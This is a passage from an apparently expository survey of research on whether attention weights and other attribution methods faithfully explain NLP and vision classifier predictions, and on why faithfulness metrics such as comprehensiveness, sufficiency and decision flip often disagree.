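| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The gap between the LSTM and the simpler model follows from how Jain and Wallace took the gradient. They held the attention weights fixed. If $v_j$ is the amount that the vector at position $j$ would add to the score at full weight, the score is $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, and its derivative with respect to word $i$ is

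$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \alpha_j \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

When the model encodes words separately, only the term $j = i$ remains. The gradient then contains the word's own attention weight as a factor, which builds in some correlation between the two. In an LSTM, every $v_j$ can depend on word $i$, so a word with almost no attention weight can still have a large gradient because it affects the vectors at other positions. Deletion showed the same contrast between the two kinds of model.

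A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and their ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and deletion. Gradients and deletion still agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that all three rankings agree on the few most important words. Someone looking for a shortcut would mostly read those words, so the correlation over the whole text may understate how useful attention is for finding shortcuts.

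### Different weights, same output

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, keeping the word vectors fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small even when one word had originally held a large weight.

Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". They found weights concentrated on "was" that left the output at 0.01, where 0 means certainly negative. They concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" was misleading as an explanation, since one highlighting "was" would fit the prediction equally well.

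Attention weights placed on entirely different tokens can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values 3, 1 and −1. Putting all the weight on the second token gives an output of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the first and the third.

The hospital summaries were a partial exception, since changing the attention weights did change the output when the model predicted diabetes. This is probably because a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis. The word "posting" was a similar sign in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, where it almost always appeared with one label. Attention may therefore expose simple shortcuts better than the results on film reviews suggest.

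The "waste" example is also inconclusive, because the review still contained "waste" when the attention weight moved to "was", and the LSTM had already processed the whole text. If the LSTM had carried information about "waste" into the vector at "was", the original heatmap would be roughly right and the substitute would be misleading. Deleting "waste" from the review, unlike moving the attention weights, would test this.

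### Removing vectors until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently tested a weaker claim, that attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They did not examine how those vectors relate to the original words. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

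Some of these models assign attention weights to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, but it changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often each carry enough evidence for the same label. The same kind of redundancy also makes occlusion fail.

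They therefore removed vectors one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They ranked the vectors by attention weight, in random order, and by the gradient of the decision score with respect to each attention weight. Attention often beat the random order, but the gradient usually beat attention. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mix neighbouring words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

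In a single attention layer, the derivative with respect to a weight measures what the vector it multiplies would add to the score. The weight itself doesn't contain this information, so ranking by gradient has an obvious advantage over ranking by weight. This does not show that gradients with respect to words are equally good, because Serrano and Smith never used them to rank words.

Attention performed best in their models without an encoder, where each vector represents one word. In those models it did about as well as the gradient or better. Models with convolutional encoders, which mix only nearby words, also changed their decisions after fewer removals than recurrent models, which read the whole text. Both results support Jain and Wallace's explanation for the low correlations, that recurrent encoders spread the information from a few words across many vectors.

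### What the reply changed

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their conclusion from the substitute weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, using the same parameters for every text. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single model would produce them. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output unchanged.

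Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They trained versions with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which here measure accuracy on the positive class. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. They dropped both datasets, because changing the weights of a layer that contributes so little cannot show whether attention explains predictions. The hockey and baseball posts had also produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's table. The score fell further on the diabetes summaries, from 0.775 to 0.706.

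They then retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them. On short film-review sentences, the weights hardly changed. On summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied widely, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found there were less remarkable than they seemed. This variation is still a problem for a developer, who could retrain the same model and get a different heatmap for the same summary.

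In a stricter version of the original test, they trained complete models to match the ordinary model's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405, on a scale where 0 means identical and about 0.69 means no overlap. Complete models can therefore have very different attention and nearly the same predictions, although the differences in attention were smaller than in the text-by-text search. On the short film-review sentences, the weights could differ by almost the maximum without affecting the predictions.

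Their last test gave the weights to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. The classifier had to combine the words using weights from one of four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
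| Taken from the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights helped the classifier more than equal weights or weights it learned itself. Weights from the model trained to differ did much worse, except on the anemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that ordinary training puts weight on words that matter, and that the substitutes are not equally good explanations. The scores show that the LSTM's weights mark words that predict the label, but not whether the LSTM itself relied on those words, because the classifier doesn't use the LSTM's other parameters.

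Wiegreffe and Pinter also object on logical grounds that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". If two models give the same predictions with different attention weights, they may be working in different ways, and each set of weights could be faithful to its own model. The second model is then no evidence against the first model's explanation. Similarly, in a single model such as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the presence of $x_2$ does not make it false that $x_1$ was enough.

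This reply answers one objection to the original weights but gives no evidence that they are faithful. It also helps less when the aim is to find spurious features. If a model could reach its prediction from either "dreadful" or an actor's name, a heatmap that highlights only "dreadful" may be faithful and still hide the shortcut. Jain and Wallace hold that a model should highlight every plausible explanation in such cases, which seems right for finding spurious features. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn researchers not to expect attention to give the one true explanation of a prediction.

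Developers have adopted the defence of attention as an explanation more readily than the warning against it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which describes a system for predicting the laws relevant to a court case, repeats the argument that attention need not be the only explanation and presents attention scores over sentences as useful explanations. However, it does test them by removing the highest-scored sentences and checking whether the predictions change.

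### Why use attention when other attributions exist

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked what these explanations were for. Most of the papers they reviewed aimed to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Gradient and occlusion methods are designed for this purpose. They usually cover the whole computation from input words to output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

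Bastings and Filippova also noticed that researchers kept judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients. If gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, a developer could use them instead. Their paper reports that people can train a model to show misleading attention weights, so a heatmap with little weight on a suspicious word does not prove that the prediction doesn't depend on that word.

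They do not reject the study of attention. Attention matters more in tasks with two sequences, such as translation, where making the weights equal badly damages performance. Even there, gradient methods have been better at matching words with their translations. In their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) add that particular attention components in BERT follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This describes how the model works in general, but doesn't explain why it labelled a particular review negative.

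The survey also covers a case in which attention could wrongly indicate a spurious feature. If someone adds random letters to every document, the attention layer may treat some of them as signs of a class because their vectors happen to resemble that of a word like "good". These letters would stand out in a heatmap even though they carry almost no information about the label.

Input attributions often disagree with each other, which weakens the case for them. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP on five text datasets. Leaving out comparisons between closely related methods, the average τ was 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On short film-review sentences, the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 with the LSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT.

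Attention's average correlation with the other methods was 0.18 for the LSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT. In DistilBERT, attention therefore agreed with the other methods slightly more than they agreed with each other. By Jain and Wallace's first criterion, none of these methods, including attention, would count as an explanation of DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to grade explanations unless they know the correct ranking. Their conclusion weakens the correlation result that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted, but it does not affect Serrano and Smith's removal experiments, which compare rankings by how the removals affect the model's decision.

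### An attention weight has no sign

Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap cannot distinguish words that support a prediction from words that oppose it. If "eastwood" has the largest weight in a review that the model calls negative, a developer might correctly identify the name as a spurious feature but conclude that the model has learned to treat it as a bad sign, when the name actually pushed the prediction towards positive and other words outweighed it.

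Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, later worked out what LIME measures in a model with one attention layer. For long texts without repeated words, and with a single set of attention weights, a word's LIME score is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha^{\circ}_t u^{\circ}_t\right).$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the word's attention weight, and $u_t$ is what its vector adds to the score when that weight is 1. The symbols with a circle are the same quantities for the placeholder token that LIME substitutes for the word. LIME therefore multiplies the attention weight by $u_t$, which can be negative or zero. If $u_t$ is zero, the later layer has cancelled the word's own contribution, however large its attention weight.

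Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the sign goes wrong in trained models. They take the feature $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and record the change in the predicted class's probability:

$$\Delta C = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus x^*}), \qquad \text{violation if } w(x^*)\cdot\Delta C < 0$$

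where $w(x^*)$ is the feature's score. Because an attention weight is positive, a violation means that the model became more confident when the most heavily weighted feature disappeared. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token or, for image regions, a zero vector.

The test covered two groups of models. The first, called general attention models in the paper, consisted mostly of LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer. The second consisted of transformers, which stack many attention layers. The table gives the share of violations, where lower is better, and comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

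| Method | Violations, general | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, general | Comprehensiveness, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 | 0.248 | 0.136 |
| Gradient times input | 0.121 | 0.501 | 0.310 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 | 0.370 | 0.120 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.359 | 0.127 |
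| The same product, combined over all layers | – | 0.212 | – | 0.318 |

In the general models, both gradient methods beat raw attention on both measures. In the transformers, gradient times input did worse than random scores on violations, and raw attention beat both gradient methods on comprehensiveness. A developer who chose a method based on the LSTM results could therefore choose badly for a transformer.

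The violation rate depends only on the direction of each change, not its size. If removing the top feature hardly affects the output, the sign of the change is close to random. In many of the cases behind the rate of 0.454 for raw attention in transformers, the top feature may therefore have had very little effect, rather than strongly opposing the prediction. Like comprehensiveness, the test also favours methods that fit the model's response to removals.

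Liu and colleagues attribute attention's failures mainly to its missing sign, but their comparison suggests that the size of the score matters at least as much. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.31. Multiplying each weight by only the sign of its gradient reduced the rate to 0.16, and multiplying by only the gradient's absolute value reduced it to 0.15, even though the resulting scores are never negative. On news articles, where raw attention had a rate of 0.28, the sign reduced it to 0.18 and the absolute value reduced it to 0.07. The absolute value plausibly helps because it moves features with large effects to the top of the list, and the largest effects usually support the class that the model chose. Multiplying by the full gradient worked best, with rates of 0.02 on Yelp reviews and 0.03 on news articles.

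Depth explains part of the difference between the two groups. In a shallow model, the attention layer is close to the output, so a weight multiplied by its gradient approximates the vector's contribution. A transformer has many non-linear layers between a word and the output, so the slope at the input can differ greatly from the effect of removing the word, as in the one-feature example of Sundararajan and colleagues. Raw attention has a different problem, because Liu and colleagues took it from the last attention layer, where each vector has already mixed with others many times. When they added non-linear layers to their simpler models on two review datasets, violations increased for almost every method.

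However, the tasks also differed, since both transformers answered questions about pictures while most of the general models classified text. A third model, BUTD, partly separates the effects of task and architecture, because it answers questions about pictures but is not a transformer. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4% on BUTD, so the task cannot explain the 42% on transformers. Raw attention had a rate of about 40% on BUTD, so much of its rise from 31% to 45% may come from the task. Even the best transformer method in the table, which combines attention and gradients over all layers, gave the top-scored feature the wrong sign in about one prediction in five.

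## One film review that two faithfulness scores rank in opposite order

In the transformers that Liu and colleagues tested, integrated gradients had fewer sign violations than raw attention but lower comprehensiveness. Faithfulness tests can disagree much more sharply than this about a single sentence. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain a convolutional network's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They then ranked the explanations by two faithfulness scores, with 1 as the best rank.

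| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision flip |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 |

A developer who trusted sufficiency would choose occlusion, which has the worst decision-flip score, and one who trusted decision flip would choose LIME, which has the worst sufficiency score.

### The other faithfulness scores

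Decision flip is the share of words one must delete, starting with the top-ranked, before the model changes its decision. Lower is better, and the score is 1 if the decision never changes. A cruder version deletes only the top word and checks whether the decision changes. Serrano and Smith had already applied the idea behind decision flip to the vectors entering an attention layer.

The correlation score deletes each word separately and compares the results with the attributions:

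$$\text{correlation} = -\rho\bigl(a_i,\; s(x_{\setminus i})\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over all words $i$. Since $s(x)$ is the same for every word, this equals the correlation between the attributions and the occlusion scores $s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$. Occlusion therefore always gets a perfect 1.

Monotonicity is the correlation between each word's attribution and the model's probability just after that word is added to the text. The text starts empty, and the words are added back in order from lowest attribution to highest.

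Infidelity treats an attribution as a prediction of how the output will respond to changes. If $I$ is a random change to the input, then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(a\cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better. If the changes remove one feature at a time, occlusion again gets a perfect score, which here is 0.

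The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, removes features one after another and averages the drop in the output over all the steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R_k})\bigr]$$

where $R_k$ contains the first $k$ features removed. Removing the highest-scored features first gives a form of comprehensiveness, where a high value is good. Removing the lowest-scored first gives a form of sufficiency, where a low value is good. The versions that average over five cut-offs, which DeYoung and colleagues used for their main comparison, are coarser forms of the same calculation.

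### How a ranking can win on one score and lose on the other

Chan and colleagues don't trace the cause of the reversal, but a very simple model can produce one. Suppose a model gives "amazingly" 4 points, "understands" and "well" 2 points each, and the other six words 0. It calls a text positive if the total is above 3.5, and the probability it gives for positive is the logistic function of the total minus 3.5. The whole sentence gets 8 points, so its probability of being positive is 0.99.

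Explanation A ranks "amazingly" first, then the six neutral words, then "understands" and "well". Explanation B ranks "understands" first, "well" second and "amazingly" third. Keeping only the top word gives a probability of 0.62 for A and 0.18 for B. Sufficiency is averaged over five cut-offs, which for this nine-word review mean keeping one, one, one, two and five words. The average is 0.37 for A and 0.56 for B, and lower is better, so A does better on this score.

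Decision flip ranks B above A. Under A, deleting "amazingly" leaves 4 points, deleting the six neutral words changes nothing, and the decision flips only at the eighth word. Under B, it flips at the third. A ranks the right word first but then puts all six neutral words above "well". In a short sentence, sufficiency depends mostly on the first word or two, while decision flip can depend on almost the whole ranking. If "well" were a spurious feature, A would hide it despite having the better sufficiency score.

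Both explanations are flawed, and the correct ranking beats them on both scores, with a sufficiency of 0.23 and a flip at the second word. When features interact, there may be no ranking that is best on both scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a model with four on-off features, all switched on. It outputs 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is on, plus 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is on. A ranking gets the best comprehensiveness, 0.6, only if it puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, because the 0.7 disappears only when both are gone. It gets the best sufficiency, 0.325, only if its top two features include one from each pair, because one of each keeps the full output. If $x_2$ is a watermark, it must be in the top two of the best ranking by comprehensiveness, but it can be missing from the top two of the best ranking by sufficiency.

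A third score, infidelity, can disagree with both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues also compute it for the four-feature model on which those two scores favoured different explanations. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. An attribution with these values has an infidelity of 0 because it matches the effect of removing each feature alone. But its top two features, 1 and 2, have a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70, both worse than the other two explanations' scores.

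### Testing the scores with random explanations

Chan and colleagues tried to find out which score to trust. They define the diagnosticity of a score $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that $F$ rates explanation $u$ above explanation $v$, given that $u$ really is more faithful. Measuring it requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge the paradox of looking for such pairs while the measurement of faithfulness is still in dispute.

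To solve this, they assumed that an attribution method's output is very likely to be more faithful than random numbers. For each dataset and model, they generated 8,000 pairs of explanations. One explanation in each pair came from a method chosen at random from LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The other gave every word a random score between 0 and 1. The three datasets contained short film-review sentences, full film reviews and news articles. The table gives the average diagnosticity over the three datasets and the average number of model queries needed to score one explanation.

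| Score | BERT | Convolutional network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, share of words | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word only | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which take little compute and are comparatively diagnostic. The figures in the last row look worse than chance because most of those comparisons are ties. Deleting one word rarely changes a decision, so both explanations usually get the same score. The other form of decision flip has a different weakness. If the model gives an empty text the same class as the full text, deleting words may never change the decision, however good the ranking.

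The assumption behind the test makes it partly circular. The correlation score compares attributions with occlusion, and occlusion supplied about one explanation in six. Occlusion explanations get a perfect 1, so the score can hardly fail on pairs that include them. Without those pairs, its diagnosticity would be only about 60% for BERT and 65% for the convolutional network. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have a milder form of the same advantage with LIME and occlusion, because all four work by deleting words.

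The assumption may also be false for some of the methods. Two of the six versions average a word's derivatives, which did badly for the plain gradient in tests by Bastings and colleagues. Chan and colleagues prove that if the chance that a pair is in the wrong order is below $\varepsilon$, the error in the measured diagnosticity is also below $\varepsilon$. They argue that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it. If $\varepsilon$ were 5%, the error could exceed the gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for both models.

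Even without these problems, the test is too weak. It shows only whether a score can distinguish a real method's explanation from random numbers. A score could pass easily and still be unable to tell a good explanation from a mediocre one, which is what a developer choosing between LIME and occlusion for the "cop story" sentence needs. The test is more useful for rejecting scores. In about a quarter of pairs, even comprehensiveness, the best of them, did not rate the real method's explanation higher. Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the test on transparent models such as linear regression, where the faithful explanation is known.

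### Disagreement on other texts

The results of DeYoung and colleagues contain a milder version of the reversal in the "cop story" sentence, which on its own could be an oddity. On five of their seven datasets, covering film reviews, fact-checking, two kinds of reading comprehension, and common-sense questions, the gradient scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. The differences in sufficiency were small, between 0.009 and 0.015, but always in the same direction, which makes noise a less likely explanation. DeYoung and colleagues wrote that they "do not privilege any one metric", and called their public ranking a "results board" instead of a leaderboard.

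LIME was the best method on both scores in six of those seven datasets, but a study published the same year favoured gradient methods. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared explanation methods on three tasks and three kinds of model. In all nine combinations, a gradient method came first or second on an average of five measures, while LIME came first in only two of the nine. Gradient methods also did best on faithfulness alone.

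Two of Atanasova and colleagues' three datasets appeared in DeYoung and colleagues' study, so the difference in texts explains only part of the conflict. The faithfulness tests also differed. Atanasova and colleagues replaced words with a mask token instead of deleting them, continued until they had masked the whole text, and recorded how far the model's performance on the true labels fell. DeYoung and colleagues stopped at half the words and recorded the probability of the predicted class.

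The overall average also includes agreement with human annotators, which measures plausibility, and how well an explanation indicates the model's confidence. LIME and other perturbation methods did best on the confidence measure, so a different choice of measures could have produced a different winner. The results also depended on the version of each method. For BERT on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, gradient times input averaged 0.796 when Atanasova and colleagues combined each word's values with the L2 norm, but 0.364 when they took the mean. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.517, ahead of occlusion at 0.323.

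### An edge detector that beats the attribution methods

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found a reversal across a whole test set of images. They trained a convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten classes and explained its predictions for 10,000 images using the plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance scores back through the network. They also included an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

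When the highest-scored pixels were removed first, gradient times input or DeepSHAP was best, depending on whether the pixels were replaced with the average colour or with random colours. When the lowest-scored pixels were removed first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition best and gradient times input last.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. The edge detector assigns low scores to large areas of uniform colour, such as sky, and painting these over with the average colour removes little that the network needs. DeepSHAP and gradient times input do poorly because they give some pixels negative scores, so those pixels are removed first. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its confidence on them could hardly rise when evidence against the prediction was removed. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both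 methods did better than random.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each score ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which several scores consistently ranked near one end of the list, the highest value was 0.37. Some of the inconsistency may be genuine, since one method could be more faithful on frogs and another on ships. Even so, a method's average score is weak evidence of how faithful its explanation of a particular image is. They tested only one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

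### Tables, and explanations made worse on purpose

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, report "little consensus" among three faithfulness scores on tabular data. One of their experiments avoids the circularity of the diagnosticity test by starting from explanations known to be correct. In a logistic regression, each feature's exact contribution is its coefficient times its value. They shuffled these explanations among a growing share of the rows, so fewer and fewer matched their inputs, and a good score should fall steadily.

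Only one of the three did, the score that measures how the model's accuracy falls as one perturbs features in order of importance. A second score, which measures how closely an explanation method's output matches the other methods' outputs, barely reacted until Barr and colleagues had shuffled half the rows. They also point out that this score will probably select a bad method if most of the candidates are bad.

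The third score, called PGI, adds random noise to the top $k$ features and measures how far the prediction moves. It did not fall steadily either, perhaps because the known answers are not the right ones for this score. Adding the same amount of noise to two features changes a linear model's output in proportion to their coefficients, whatever the features' current values. PGI therefore tends to be higher for explanations that rank features by coefficient, while the known answers rank them by coefficient times value. Han and colleagues found the same difference when they compared setting features to zero with adding noise.

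PGI also depended heavily on its settings. Barr and colleagues compared four baselines for integrated gradients on a dataset of spam emails. The best baseline was examples of the opposite class for $k$ up to 11, a sample of the training data for $k$ from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger $k$. With one type of noise, random explanations ranked above integrated gradients with the median baseline.

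### When random scores look as good as real explanations

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten attribution methods on three image transformers and three datasets. On the usual scores based on removing pixels, random attributions did about as well as several advanced methods and sometimes better. Integrated gradients ranked first on three scores that remove the pixels with the highest attributions first, but last on one that removes those with the lowest attributions first.

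One photograph of a linnet shows how random attributions can score so well. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 for all three explanations tested, including the random one, and confidence stayed low as more pixels were removed. AOPC averages the drop over all these steps, so all three got high scores. The drop may have more to do with how strange a photograph looks with 30% of its pixels missing than with the importance of those particular pixels.

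Wu and colleagues propose a replacement, SaCo, which sorts the pixels by attribution, divides them into ten equal groups, and removes each group separately from the intact image rather than cumulatively. It then compares every pair of groups. If removing the group with the higher attribution has at least as large an effect, SaCo adds the difference between the two groups' attributions to a total. Otherwise, it subtracts that difference. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1. Random attributions averaged 0 in the experiments, as they should.

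SaCo's correlation with the older scores was only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the older scores miss faithfulness, but a defect in SaCo could equally explain the low correlation, so the result on random attributions is the better argument. Because SaCo removes one group at a time, it can miss redundancy between groups, as occlusion does between words. Its ranking of methods also depends on the number of groups. Partial LRP scored higher than ATTCAT with five groups (0.46 to 0.32) but lower with 20 (0.23 to 0.36).

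### Comparing explanations of different models

All the comparisons so far hold the model fixed. Researchers also use these scores to argue that one model is easier to explain than another, and Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC across models. They show why this is unsafe with two linear models of four on-off features, all switched on:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

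The correct attributions are the coefficients. Removing the features of $f_1$ in the correct order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for $f_2$ is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because $f_2$ relies mostly on one feature. If that feature is a watermark, the model with the shortcut would appear to have the more faithful explanations.

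The range of possible scores differs between trained networks too. On the same dataset, the highest achievable AOPC averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or poor. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

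Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of the features, which is possible only for very short texts. For longer texts, a beam search estimates the limits by building up rankings one feature at a time and keeping only the most promising. The correct attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ both get a normalised comprehensiveness of 1.

Rescaling makes scores from different models comparable, but it cannot resolve the "cop story" reversal because it doesn't change which explanation ranks first for a single model and input.

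Edin and colleagues credit Zhou and Shah (2022) with inspiring the search for the highest AOPC. The search returns a ranking of the features, which is itself an explanation. If comprehensiveness were the same as faithfulness, people could optimise it directly and would need LIME or integrated gradients only to save time. But in the model with two pairs of interchangeable features, optimising comprehensiveness gives a different ranking from optimising sufficiency, so someone still has to decide which score measures what they want to know.

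### Different questions or bad measurements

Shanklin and colleagues argue that this decision is unavoidable. In their scheme, every faithfulness score requires three choices: how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight existing scores in this form and sort them into three groups by the first choice.

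| Group | What the explanation claims | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attributions predict how the output changes | Infidelity; correlation between attributions and output changes for sets of features |
| Dependence | The output moves when the top features change | Comprehensiveness; AOPC; PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The top features keep the output high, or changing the others leaves it alone | Sufficiency; restoring pixels in order; the counterpart of PGI for low-ranked features |

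Decision flip fits best under dependence, though it is not one of the eight. On this reading, the two rankings of the "cop story" explanations don't contradict each other. LIME may have found words that were necessary for the prediction, while occlusion may have found words that were enough to support it.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. All the scores require an explanation to be accurate about the model, but one can judge the accuracy only of a definite claim, and a list of numbers is not one. They reject two other accounts of why the scores disagree. The first is that researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness. In that case, researchers would disagree about what kind of fact makes an explanation accurate, but all eight scores check explanations against the model's outputs on chosen inputs. The second is that the scores are noisy measurements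 of one quantity, but each score defines a different quantity. Their remedy is to justify a score by the explanation's use, which they attempt for the notices that lenders send to refused borrowers.

Tomsett and colleagues support the view that some scores are simply poor measurements. They regard reliability as a minimum requirement, and the scores they tested did not meet it. Random attributions that match advanced methods are also hard to explain as measuring something different, because a random ranking contains no information about the model.

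The two views explain different results. Incomplete specification explains the conflict between sufficiency and decision flip well, and probably also PGI's behaviour in the shuffling experiment. It explains less well why the best method changed when Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, because both versions of the score test the same claim, that the output depends on the top pixels. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement belongs to the specification or to the measurement. They could call the two fills different sets of comparisons, but if every change of setting creates a new and equally legitimate score, no result could count against any score. Unless a developer has a reason to care about one fill colour in particular, it seems better to treat the disagreement between fills as measurement error.

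The edge detector is a harder case because its good score need not be a mistake. Its map gives little importance to the uniform areas of a photograph, and the network may well make little use of them. But the map would be the same for a network that relies on a watermark and for one that ignores it, and no score calculated on a single network would reveal this.

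## Deleting words and pixels gives the model inputs it has never seen

In the linnet photograph, removing random pixels lowered the network's confidence about as much as removing the highest-scored ones. A photograph with 30% of its pixels missing is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The output may therefore drop after a deletion because the deleted feature mattered to the prediction or because the model handles damaged inputs poorly. This problem affects comprehensiveness, sufficiency and other removal scores, as well as occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which also run the model on inputs with parts missing.

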